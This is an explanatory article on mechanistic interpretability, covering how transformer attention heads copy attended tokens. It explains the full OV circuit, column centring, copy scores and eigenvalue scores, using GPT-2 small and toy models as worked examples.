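# Copying heads in transformers: reading from the weights what an attention head promotes

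## How an attention head changes the next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from one word to another. Some trained heads copy the words they attend to, so attending to "Mary" earlier in a sentence makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. Others raise the probability of words that go with the attended word, or lower the probability of the attended word itself. A head's weights, the numbers set by training, partly show what the head tends to do, and a researcher can often work this out by multiplying a few matrices, without running the model on any text.

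The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into readable algorithms. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out most of the field's vocabulary for attention heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), a study of toy transformers with at most two layers.

### From a prompt to a set of probabilities

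A reader expects the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" to continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) uses prompts of this form to trace how GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, arrives at the same answer.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. This prompt has fourteen tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and many common words have several, because "Mary" with and without a leading space are different tokens, as are capitalised and uncapitalised forms.

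The model then converts each token to a vector by looking up its column in the embedding matrix $W_E$, which has one column per vocabulary entry. In GPT-2 small, each column holds 768 numbers. The model also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, because the lookup alone would give both occurrences of "John" the same vector.

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the sum of the token's embedding and its position vector. Each layer reads this vector and adds its results back in. A layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only place in the network where information passes between positions. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function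 to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 dimensions. After the last layer, the vector at the final "to" is the sum of that token's embedding, its position vector and everything the heads and MLPs added at that position.

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns this final vector into one logit per vocabulary entry, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. Each logit is the dot product of the final vector with the token's row of $W_U$. Because multiplication by $W_U$ is linear, the logits can be written as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A head's own term is its direct effect on the prediction. The head can also have indirect effects, when later layers use its output.

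GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each attention or MLP block and again before the unembedding. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the split into separate terms is exact only with the divisor held fixed. This dependence is one source of error in reading predictions off weights.

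### Why only differences between logits matter

Logits can be any real number. The softmax function converts them into probabilities, and for a token $k$ with logit $\ell_k$ it gives

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With logits of 7, 6 and 5 the answer is exactly the same, because adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$, and the factor cancels. A head that raises every logit by five therefore does nothing at all to the prediction.

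The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_a / p_b = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}$. Wang and colleagues therefore measured performance on their task mainly by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but many other tokens could follow "gave a drink to", and the correct name's probability averaged 49%.

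A change in one token's logit means little on its own, because its effect depends on how the other logits change. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" when it attends to "Mary", it makes "Mary" more likely only if it adds less than 2 to the logits of most competing tokens. A head can also promote "Mary" without changing its logit, by lowering the logits of all other tokens.

### What one head adds to the stream

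A head works at every position at once, but it is easiest to follow at one. The position where the head writes is called the destination, and the positions it reads from are called the sources. In the example, the destination is the final "to", and the sources are all fourteen tokens up to and including it, because a head in this kind of model cannot attend to later tokens.

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at source $j$ when it reaches the head. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which compresses it into a much shorter value vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors. The weights $A_{ij}$, the attention that destination $i$ pays to source $j$, are never negative and sum to 1. Finally it multiplies the average by $W_O$, which expands the 64 numbers back to 768, and adds the result to the stream at the destination. Collapsing those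 steps gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

where $h_i$ is what the head writes at position $i$. Everything the head contributes is in this one line. (Implementations usually stack all the heads' averages in a layer and multiply them by one big output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled, but Elhage and colleagues show that the arithmetic is the same as running each head separately and adding up the results.)

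The attention weights come from a separate calculation with its own two matrices. $W_Q$ turns the stream at the destination into a query vector and $W_K$ turns the stream at each source into a key vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score, and a softmax over the sources turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

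Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, again 64 in GPT-2 small.

A head comprises two operations that share no weights. The QK circuit, built from $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determines which sources the head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what the head writes given that attention. On the prompts about Mary and John, the three heads that most raise the correct name's logit attend to that name from the last position with an average weight of 0.59. When the correct name is Mary, the output of such a head at the last token, "to", is mostly $0.59 \times W_{OV}\, x_{\text{Mary}}$, with smaller contributions from the other positions it attends to. Whether that vector raises the logit of "Mary", "John" or "the" depends on $W_{OV}$ and on the later computation that maps the vector to logits.

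A high attention weight does not guarantee a large output. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes attend to a default token, such as the first one in the text, when nothing in the context matches their queries. The value vector at that token is small, so the head writes almost nothing despite the high attention weight. They therefore recommend looking at attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, rather than the weights alone.

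### Freezing the attention pattern

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the two circuits can be studied separately, even though both take the same residual stream as input. Suppose we run the model once on a text and record every head's attention weights. If we then run it again on the same text, inserting the recorded weights instead of doing the QK calculation, the output is identical. In this second run, the attention weights $A_{ij}$ are constants.

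With those numbers fixed, the equation for $h_i$ is linear in the vectors $x_j$. Double the vector at a source and its contribution to the head's output doubles. Split the vector into parts and the output splits the same way. The second property does the real work, because the residual stream at "Mary" is already a sum: the embedding of "Mary" plus whatever earlier layers added. If $r$ stands for those additions, the position vector included, then

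$$W_{OV}\, x_{\text{Mary}} = W_{OV} W_E\, t_{\text{Mary}} + W_{OV}\, r$$

where $t_{\text{Mary}}$ is a vector with a 1 in the slot for "Mary" and 0 everywhere else, so that multiplying it by $W_E$ picks out the right column. One can ask what the head does with the bare token and treat the remainder as a separate question, which may or may not turn out to matter much.

In the toy models without MLPs that Elhage and colleagues studied, the logits of the whole model are a linear function of the input tokens if all attention patterns are frozen and layer normalisation is ignored. MLPs break this linearity because they are non-linear even when the attention patterns are frozen. Each individual head is still linear in a full-size model when its attention pattern is frozen.

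Freezing attention means only that two destinations that attend equally to the same source get the same vector from it. The attention weights still matter, and changing one word of the prompt generally changes them, including the weights on other words, because they have to sum to 1.

Elhage and colleagues observed an odd consequence of this in their one-layer models. Suppose a single head has learned to use an earlier "keep" to predict "mind" after "in" (keep in mind) and "bay" after "at" (keep at bay). The QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV matrix raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The OV matrix's output doesn't depend on which preposition is attending, so the head must also raise "bay" after "in" and "mind" after "at". They found that such errors were common in the weights, which is what one would expect if the separation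 between the two circuits is a fact about how heads compute and not just a convenient way of writing the equation.

### Notation, and the model behind much of the evidence

The products above treat vectors as columns, so matrices apply from right to left. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding on its right and the unembedding on its left gives the full OV circuit, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which links attended tokens to the tokens they promote. Its columns correspond to source tokens and its rows to output tokens. Ferrando and colleagues, among others, treat vectors as rows and write the transposed matrix as $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, so the source tokens are in the rows. A reader who mixes up the two conventions will confuse the tokens that a given token promotes with the tokens that promote it.

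A label such as L10H7 means layer 10, head 7. Both counts start from 0, so this is the eighth head of the eleventh layer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses this form, while Wang and colleagues call the same head 10.7.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and accepts up to 1,024 tokens. It is the smallest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues trained for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, using about 8 million web documents linked from upvoted Reddit posts. The paper reported 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, so findings about its heads need checking before anyone extends them to far larger models.

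GPT-2 small uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so $W_U$ is $W_E$ transposed, and this matters a good deal for copying. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook, confirms this in code by comparing the two entry by entry. The notebook also skips all twelve layers and multiplies token embeddings directly by the unembedding. For " aunt", the highest scores go to " aunt" itself, then " Aunt", " niece", " grandmother" and " uncle". A token's embedding thus already points toward the logits of that token and related tokens. A head in this model that passed along the main directions of an embedding without much change would raise the logits of both the attended token and related tokens.

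## The full OV circuit: a table from attended token to promoted tokens

A head in GPT-2 small writes a vector of 768 numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that, layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the predictions. Inspecting individual entries of $W_{OV}$ is therefore not much use. Tokens do have fixed meanings, and they are what the network takes as input and predicts as output. Multiplying $W_{OV}$ by the embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other turns it into a map from tokens to tokens.

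### Multiplying out a one-layer model

The smallest model that contains a head has one attention layer and no MLPs. In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the position signal goes only into the queries and keys, so the vector that reaches the head at position $j$ is simply the token's embedding, $W_E t_j$. Each head $h$ adds its output to the stream, which at destination $i$ becomes

$$x_i' = W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

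Multiplying by $W_U$ gives the logits:

$$\ell_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right) t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term in the sum follows one path from an input token to the logits. The first term skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so all it can contribute is statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term goes through exactly one head, and the matrix in brackets is that head's full OV circuit:

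$$M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Layer normalisation complicates this only a little in a one-layer model. The head reads only embeddings, so one can normalise every column of $W_E$ in advance, as Elhage and colleagues did, and then ignore the normalisation before the head. The normalisation before the unembedding still rescales its input by an amount that depends on the text.

Models such as GPT-2 add a position vector to the residual stream, so they need one more term. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits the OV circuit of a one-layer, one-head model of this kind into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on the position. $M$ is the token part.

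### What the entries mean

$M$ has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry $M_{ba}$, in row $b$ and column $a$, is the amount the head adds to the logit of token $b$ for each unit of attention it gives to token $a$.

Each column lists the head's effect on every output token's logit when it attends to one token. Sorting the "Mary" column in descending order shows which next tokens the head promotes most when it attends to "Mary". Each row shows which attended tokens raise or lower one output token's logit. The diagonal entry $M_{aa}$ is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit, and an off-diagonal entry is the effect on a different token's logit.

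The table $M$ does not depend on the destination token. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, a study of how much a single attention layer can memorise, Wong (2025) stacks one copy of the table for each possible destination token and compares the result to a loaf of sliced bread with identical slices.

### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is just "Paris", "France" and "the", and the residual stream has two dimensions. Let the embeddings be $(1, 0)$ for "Paris", $(0, 1)$ for "France" and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for "the", and let the unembedding be the transpose of the embedding, as in GPT-2 small:

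$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Take the simplest head first, with $W_{OV}$ equal to the identity matrix, so that the head writes exactly what it reads. When it attends to "Paris" it writes $(1, 0)$. The dot products of that vector with the three rows of $W_U$ are 1, 0 and 0.5, and these make up the "Paris" column. Doing the same for the other two tokens fills in the table:

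$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attending to "Paris" raises "Paris" most, and attending to "France" raises "France" most. This head copies.

Now let $W_{OV}$ swap the two coordinates. The head reads $(1, 0)$ at "Paris" and writes $(0, 1)$, and the "Paris" column becomes $(0, 1, 0.5)$. The largest entry belongs to "France", so the head promotes a related token over the attended one. If $W_{OV}$ is minus the identity, the head writes $(-1, 0)$ and the column is $(-1, 0, -0.5)$, so the head suppresses "Paris".

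### Why the columns need centring

The "the" column of the copying head is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Attending to "the" raises all three logits by the same amount, which softmax cancels, so the prediction doesn't change and the positive diagonal entry doesn't indicate copying. The diagonal entry of "Paris" also overstates copying, because the column raises the three logits by 0.5 on average and that average has no effect.

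The remedy is to subtract from each column its own mean:

$$\tilde{M}_{ba} = M_{ba} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} M_{ca}$$

where $n$ is the size of the vocabulary. The "the" column becomes $(0, 0, 0)$, and the "Paris" column becomes $(0.5, -0.5, 0)$. Nothing about the model's behaviour changes, only the numbers on the page. One can get the same result for all heads at once by subtracting the average row of $W_U$ from every row. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of an open-source library for interpretability work, does this by default, and its documentation gives the reason that a component which adds something to every logit would otherwise mislead the researcher.

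Centring also turns up something odd about the other two heads:

| $W_{OV}$ | Vector written at "Paris" | "Paris" column (Paris, France, the) | Centred column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Swap | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Minus identity | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The head that promotes "France" and the head that suppresses "Paris" have the same three centred columns. In a vocabulary this small, the two heads have identical effects on the probabilities, because any probability "Paris" loses goes to "France".

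Adding a fourth token, "green", with embedding $(0, 0)$ distinguishes the swap from minus the identity, because its logit is always 0. Under the swap, "France" rises above "green" while "Paris" stays level with it. Under minus the identity, "Paris" falls below "green" while "France" stays level with it. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of unrelated tokens that can serve as this reference, so promoting a related token and suppressing the attended token are different effects there. The distinction still depends on each token's logit relative to the others, so the sign of a single raw entry can't settle it.

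The mean is a convenient reference point, but it counts every vocabulary entry equally, including thousands of fragments that could never come next in a given sentence. A positive centred entry means that the head promotes a token relative to the average vocabulary entry. Whether it promotes "Mary" over "John" depends on the difference between their entries in the same column, which centring does not change.

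Subtracting the mean of each row, by contrast, removes a real part of the head's effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "the" no matter which token it attends to, then every column has a high entry for "the". Because the attention weights sum to 1, the head adds that 2 at every position whatever the text, which makes "the" more likely. But this part of the output carries no information about the earlier tokens. When the same few tokens appear at the top of every column, a constant contribution of this kind is a likely cause.

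### Scaling and adding columns

Entries in $M$ are effects per unit of attention. If the copying head gives "Paris" a weight of 0.4, its centred contribution is

$$0.4 \times (0.5, -0.5, 0) = (0.2, -0.2, 0)$$

The logit gap between "Paris" and "France" widens by 0.4, which multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "France" by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5. If the three tokens started equally likely, their probabilities become roughly 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33.

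The head's contribution is always an attention-weighted average of columns, so it also depends on where the other 0.6 of the attention goes. If it goes to "the", it has no effect, and the numbers above don't change. If it goes to "France", the raw output is $0.4 \times (1, 0, 0.5) + 0.6 \times (0, 1, 0.5) = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5)$, and "France" has the highest score.

Wong gives an example, built by hand, in which no single column holds the answer. A one-head model has to complete sentences about three people. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born in Singapore and lives there, and Colin was born in Malaysia and lives there. The head pays half its attention to the name and half to the verb, and its table (turned round here so that columns are attended tokens) is:

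| Output | Astrid | Bernard | Colin | born_in | lives_in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For "Bernard lives_in", half of the "Bernard" column plus half of the "lives_in" column gives Malaysia 1 and Singapore 2, so Singapore is correctly predicted. The other five sentences also come out right, even though the "Astrid" column is all zeros. The verb columns supply default answers that happen to fit Astrid, and the columns for Bernard and Colin are large enough to override those defaults. The zeros therefore don't mean that the head stores nothing relevant to Astrid, and the "lives_in" column doesn't mean that everyone lives in Malaysia, since Bernard lives in Singapore. Wong concludes that the table need not resemble the facts it encodes, even when someone has chosen the weights to be simple.

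### Billions of entries, 64 dimensions

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, $M$ has about 2.5 billion entries. At 32-bit precision, storing it takes around 10 gigabytes for one head of GPT-2 small and nearly 1.5 terabytes for all 144 heads. Elhage and colleagues compare a one-layer model expanded this way to a pile of cards that are each readable but too numerous for anyone to hold in their head.

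Very little of that bulk is independent information. The product splits in the middle:

$$M = (W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)$$

In GPT-2 small, the left factor is 50,257 × 64 and the right factor is 64 × 50,257. Together they hold about 6.4 million numbers, roughly 400 times fewer than $M$. The right factor maps each attended token to 64 numbers, and the left factor maps those to 50,257 logit changes. Every column of $M$ is therefore a weighted sum of the same 64 patterns over the vocabulary, so the rank of $M$ is at most 64, the head dimension.

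The three-token example has the same structure on a small scale. Its three-by-three table has rank 2 rather than 3 because the "the" column is half the "Paris" column plus half the "France" column.

A head can copy even though its table has low rank. Suppose all 50,257 tokens sit at different points on a circle of radius 1, and each entry of the table is the dot product of two tokens' vectors. The table has rank 2, but each token has the largest entry in its own column, because a vector of length 1 has a larger dot product with itself than with any other vector of length 1. Low rank does rule out a perfectly clean copy, in which each token raises only itself, because that table would need rank 50,257. On the circle, a token's neighbours get almost as large a boost as the token itself. Having 64 dimensions leaves much more room than two, but some spillover to other tokens is unavoidable. As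 expected, the copying heads Elhage and colleagues found raise the attended token and, to a lesser extent, tokens similar to it.

The 64 dimensions also limit a head to reading from and writing to a small subspace of the residual stream. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes this point and reports that, in the model it studies, attention to the previous token uses subspaces that do not overlap. Two heads can therefore attend to the same word but move different information from it, so their tables will look different even though their attention patterns look alike.

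The 64 numbers have no individual meaning, because only the product $W_{OV}$ determines what the head does. Multiplying $W_V$ by any invertible $64 \times 64$ matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse leaves that product unchanged. TransformerLens has an experimental option that uses this freedom to choose factors with perpendicular directions, which it finds by singular value decomposition.

In practice, nobody needs to store the full table. A researcher can keep the two factors and multiply out one column at a time, or search block by block for the largest entries. The next section covers single numbers that summarise the whole of $M$. For recent models, researchers at Anthropic often use learned features in place of tokens, because later heads read much more than a token's identity. These features are directions in the residual stream that tend to have a recognisable meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath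 and colleagues, 2026) expresses a head's output as a sum over pairs of them.

### Skip-trigrams

$M$ does not show where the head attends. For a one-layer model, a second vocabulary-by-vocabulary table, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score between each destination token and each source token. Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams and write as "source … destination output". The source can be anywhere earlier in the text, and the output comes right after the destination.

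One example is "Israel … K nes". The head at "K" attends back to "Israel" and makes "nes" more likely, which continues the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. In another example, an earlier "lambda" makes "lambda" more likely after the opening of a LaTeX formula.

A third kind comes from how the tokenizer treats spaces. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads at "R" attend back to " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". In $M$, this is an off-diagonal entry in the " Ralph" column, even though the head is copying the name in the ordinary sense.

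Skip-trigrams read from the weights need careful interpretation. Attention scores are comparable only among sources competing for the same destination, because adding a constant to all of a destination's scores doesn't change its attention weights. Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise the scores across destinations. They also warn that a head may have a zero entry for an obviously useful pattern because another head already implements it.

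The attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens in the context, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If "keep" scores 3 points above each of nine other tokens, it gets a weight of 0.69. Adding one token that scores 3 points above "keep" lowers that weight to 0.05. The "keep" column of $M$ hasn't changed, but "keep" now has almost no effect on the prediction. A list of skip-trigrams therefore summarizes the two tables well, but it doesn't fully describe even a one-layer model.

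### Errors that the factored form forces

For a source token $a$, a destination token $b$ and an output token $c$, the head's contribution to the logit of $c$ is the attention from $b$ to $a$ times the entry $M_{ca}$. Elhage and colleagues write this as $f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$, where neither factor depends on both the destination and the output.

This accounts for the "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" errors of the previous section. Let "in" attend to "keep" with weight $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ and "at" with weight $\alpha_{\text{at}}$, and let $m$ and $b$ be the centred entries for "mind" and "bay" in the "keep" column. The head makes four changes:

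| | "mind" | "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| after "keep … in" | $\alpha_{\text{in}}\, m$ | $\alpha_{\text{in}}\, b$ |
| after "keep … at" | $\alpha_{\text{at}}\, m$ | $\alpha_{\text{at}}\, b$ |

A head can raise both correct phrases only if both attention weights and both OV entries are positive. All four products are then positive, so any head that raises the two correct phrases also raises the two wrong ones.

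These errors can do little harm. If the direct path from "in" already puts the logit of "mind" 4 points above that of "bay", and the head then raises both by 2, "mind" remains about 55 times as likely as "bay". The head still helps by raising "mind" relative to thousands of other words. Elhage and colleagues guess that the benefit outweighs the errors overall. They did not measure how much the errors reduce accuracy, or how far the errors persist in larger models, where they expected other components to partly hide them.

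A second head can remove the error if one head attends to "keep" from "in" and the other attends to it from "at". But *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* argues that when more skip-trigrams share a source token than there are heads, the model can't give each pattern its own head and may instead use superposition, spreading several patterns over the same heads so that the wrong outputs cancel in the sum.

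Researchers at Anthropic later reported, in an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, significant evidence of such superposition in real language models. They also found that attention patterns fall on a continuous spectrum, from those that use a single OV dimension to encode a skip-trigram to those that use many dimensions to copy large chunks of information. When several heads share a pattern in this way, an entry that looks like a mistake in one head's table may be cancelled by an entry in another head's table.

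## How to test whether a head copies

A copying head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to other tokens, for most tokens in the vocabulary. Reading all 50,257 columns of $M$ to check this is impractical, so researchers reduce the matrix to one number per head. They use several such numbers, which can give conflicting results for the same head. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they found it hard to settle on the right definition of copying, probably because many slightly different definitions are possible.

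### The diagonal

The most direct test uses the centred diagonal entries $\tilde{M}_{aa}$, which measure how attending to each token affects that token's own logit. One can count the positive entries or take the mean of all the entries, and both take little compute using the two factors of $M$. Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonal entries in their toy models tended strongly to be positive.

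A positive diagonal entry is a weak condition, though. If attending to "France" adds 1 to the logit of "France" and 6 to that of "Paris", the diagonal entry is positive, but the head mainly promotes "Paris". The mean can also mislead, because a few large entries can outweigh many small ones. If one token in ten has an entry of +10 and the other nine have −1, the mean is +0.1, even though attending to a token lowers that token's logit for 90% of the tokens.

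### The copy score

The copy score is the share of tokens that appear among the $k$ most promoted outputs of their own column:

$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{a : M_{aa} \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of column } a\}$$

With $k = 1$, a token counts only if the head promotes it above all others. With a slightly larger $k$, it can still count if variants of the same word, such as one with a capital letter or a leading space, rank above it. Centring doesn't change the score, because subtracting a constant from a column leaves the order of its entries unchanged. A table of random numbers would score about $k/n$, which is 0.01% for $k = 5$ in GPT-2 small.

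*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes how to compute such a score in a model with MLPs. The procedure takes the residual stream after the first MLP layer instead of the bare embedding, multiplies it by the head's OV matrix, and converts the result to logits. The score is the fraction of chosen keywords that appear among the five tokens with the highest logits. The choice of keyword determines what the score measures. The paper's "successor score", for example, measures how often the head, given an integer, puts the next integer in the top five.

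The result covers only the tokens on the researcher's list. Wang and colleagues introduced copy scores for heads that move people's names, and a head that scores high on names may not score high on verbs or punctuation. The same count also works for the lowest entries in a column. McDougall and colleagues found that, for L10H7, 84.70% of GPT-2 small's tokens are among the ten lowest entries in their own column.

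The copy score also ignores the size of a head's effect. A head that raises the logit of every attended token by 0.001 and changes no other logits gets a perfect score. A token in sixth place also counts the same as one in last place.

### Sets of tokens that raise one another

Some heads copy in a looser sense than the copy score allows. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Suppose the vocabulary is "he", "him", "she" and "her", and attending to any of them raises the tokens of the same gender by 1 and lowers the others by 1:

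$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every diagonal entry is positive, but attending to "he" promotes "him" exactly as much as "he". If there were hundreds of masculine tokens instead of two, the attended word would rarely be in the top five, so the copy score would be close to zero.

The eigenvalues of $M$ capture what this head does. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv = \lambda v$. Because $M$ acts on tokens, $v$ is a weighted list of tokens, and a positive $\lambda$ means the head multiplies every weight in the list by the same positive number. Here $v = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ gives $Mv = (4, 4, -4, -4)$, so the eigenvalue is 4. Elhage and colleagues describe a positive eigenvalue roughly as a set of tokens that raise one another's probability. Since most eigenvectors have entries of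 both signs, there are usually two sets, and the tokens in each raise the probability of their own set and lower that of the other. The sets can be as broad as all singular and all plural words or as narrow as the different spellings of one word.

A negative eigenvalue reverses the effect, so tokens in a set lower one another. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs and correspond to rotations, in which the head turns one combination of tokens into another. A head that raised "Tuesday" when it attended to "Monday", "Wednesday" when it attended to "Tuesday", and so on through the week would have seven eigenvalues evenly spaced on a circle in the complex plane, adding up to zero.

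The eigenvalue score puts all of this into one number:

$$\text{eigenvalue score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

where $|\lambda_i|$ is the length of $\lambda_i$ as a point in the complex plane. The imaginary parts cancel in the numerator. The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are real and positive, −1 if all are real and negative, and 0 for the weekday head.

This ratio weights each eigenvalue by its size, so it is not the fraction of eigenvalues that are positive, though papers sometimes describe it that way. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses that name but reports a value of −0.65 for one of its QK matrices, and a fraction can't be negative. If all the eigenvalues are real, a score of $s$ means that positive ones make up $(1+s)/2$ of the total magnitude, so a score of 0.6 corresponds to 80%. A single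 score can also hide how the eigenvalues are distributed. In the same paper's small two-head model, the first head copies, while the second has an OV matrix with half its eigenvalues real and positive and the other half complex with negative real parts.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies transformers that continue sequences of vectors. The OV matrices of their second-layer heads look like a negative identity matrix, and the eigenvalue score confirms that these heads copy negatively. Earlier layers already approximate the right answer, and the second-layer heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them.

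### What an untrained head would score

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which an untrained head provides. Its weights are drawn at random, symmetrically around zero, so $W_O$ is exactly as likely as $-W_O$. Replacing $W_O$ with $-W_O$ flips the sign of $M$ and of all its eigenvalues, so positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common on average.

Elhage and colleagues compare this case to Ginibre matrices, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers and whose eigenvalues, many of them complex, are well understood. $M$ is a product of several matrices, so it is not strictly a Ginibre matrix, but the spectra of their randomly initialised heads looked similar. The eigenvalue score of a 64 × 64 Ginibre matrix is typically within a few hundredths of zero. A trained head with a score of 0.3 is far from random, although it may be equally far from copying cleanly.

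### Centring before taking eigenvalues

The three toy heads in the previous section show that the score can depend on a part of $M$ that doesn't affect predictions.

| $W_{OV}$ | Nonzero eigenvalues of $M$ | Score | Nonzero eigenvalue after centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.5, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap | 1.5, −1 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Minus identity | −1.5, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The swap and the minus identity have the same effect on the probabilities, but their raw scores are 0.2 and −1. The eigenvector with eigenvalue ±1.5 is $(1, 1, 1)$, which shifts all three logits equally. In a head with 64 nonzero eigenvalues, such a shift will usually distort the score less, but centring is still worth doing because it takes almost no computation.

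### From billions of entries to a 64 × 64 matrix

Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,257 × 50,257 table directly is hopeless on ordinary hardware. Elhage and colleagues avoid it with a standard identity. Let $A = W_U W_O$ and $B = W_V W_E$ be the two factors of $M$, so that $M = AB$. If $ABx = \lambda x$ and $\lambda$ is not zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$(BA)(Bx) = \lambda\,(Bx)$$

so $Bx$ is an eigenvector of $BA$ with the same eigenvalue. ($Bx$ can't be zero, because then $\lambda x$ would be too.) The argument also runs in reverse, so the nonzero eigenvalues of $M$ are exactly those of

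$$BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O$$

which in GPT-2 small has 64 rows and 64 columns. The product $W_E W_U$ in the middle is the same for every head. One computation of it, at roughly 30 billion multiplications, serves all 144 heads, and the rest takes a laptop a few seconds.

The identity doesn't hold for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $A$ is the column $(1, 0)$ and $B$ is the row $(0, 1)$, then $AB$ contains a 1 but $BA$ is zero, so their norms differ. Elhage and colleagues' software library applied a similar shortcut to this norm, which made one diagram in their paper wrong. They later published a correction, which showed more interaction between heads in their two-layer model than they had first reported.

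### Ten heads out of twelve

Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue score to a one-layer model with twelve heads and judged ten of them to be "significantly copying". This agreed with what they saw when they read the largest entries of the expanded tables, so two independent checks support the claim. However, they judged "significantly" from a histogram, not a fixed threshold, and the count comes from a single toy model.

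All ten heads copy, but that alone doesn't make them redundant. Their QK circuits direct attention only to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the model copies a word into places where it fits the local statistics.

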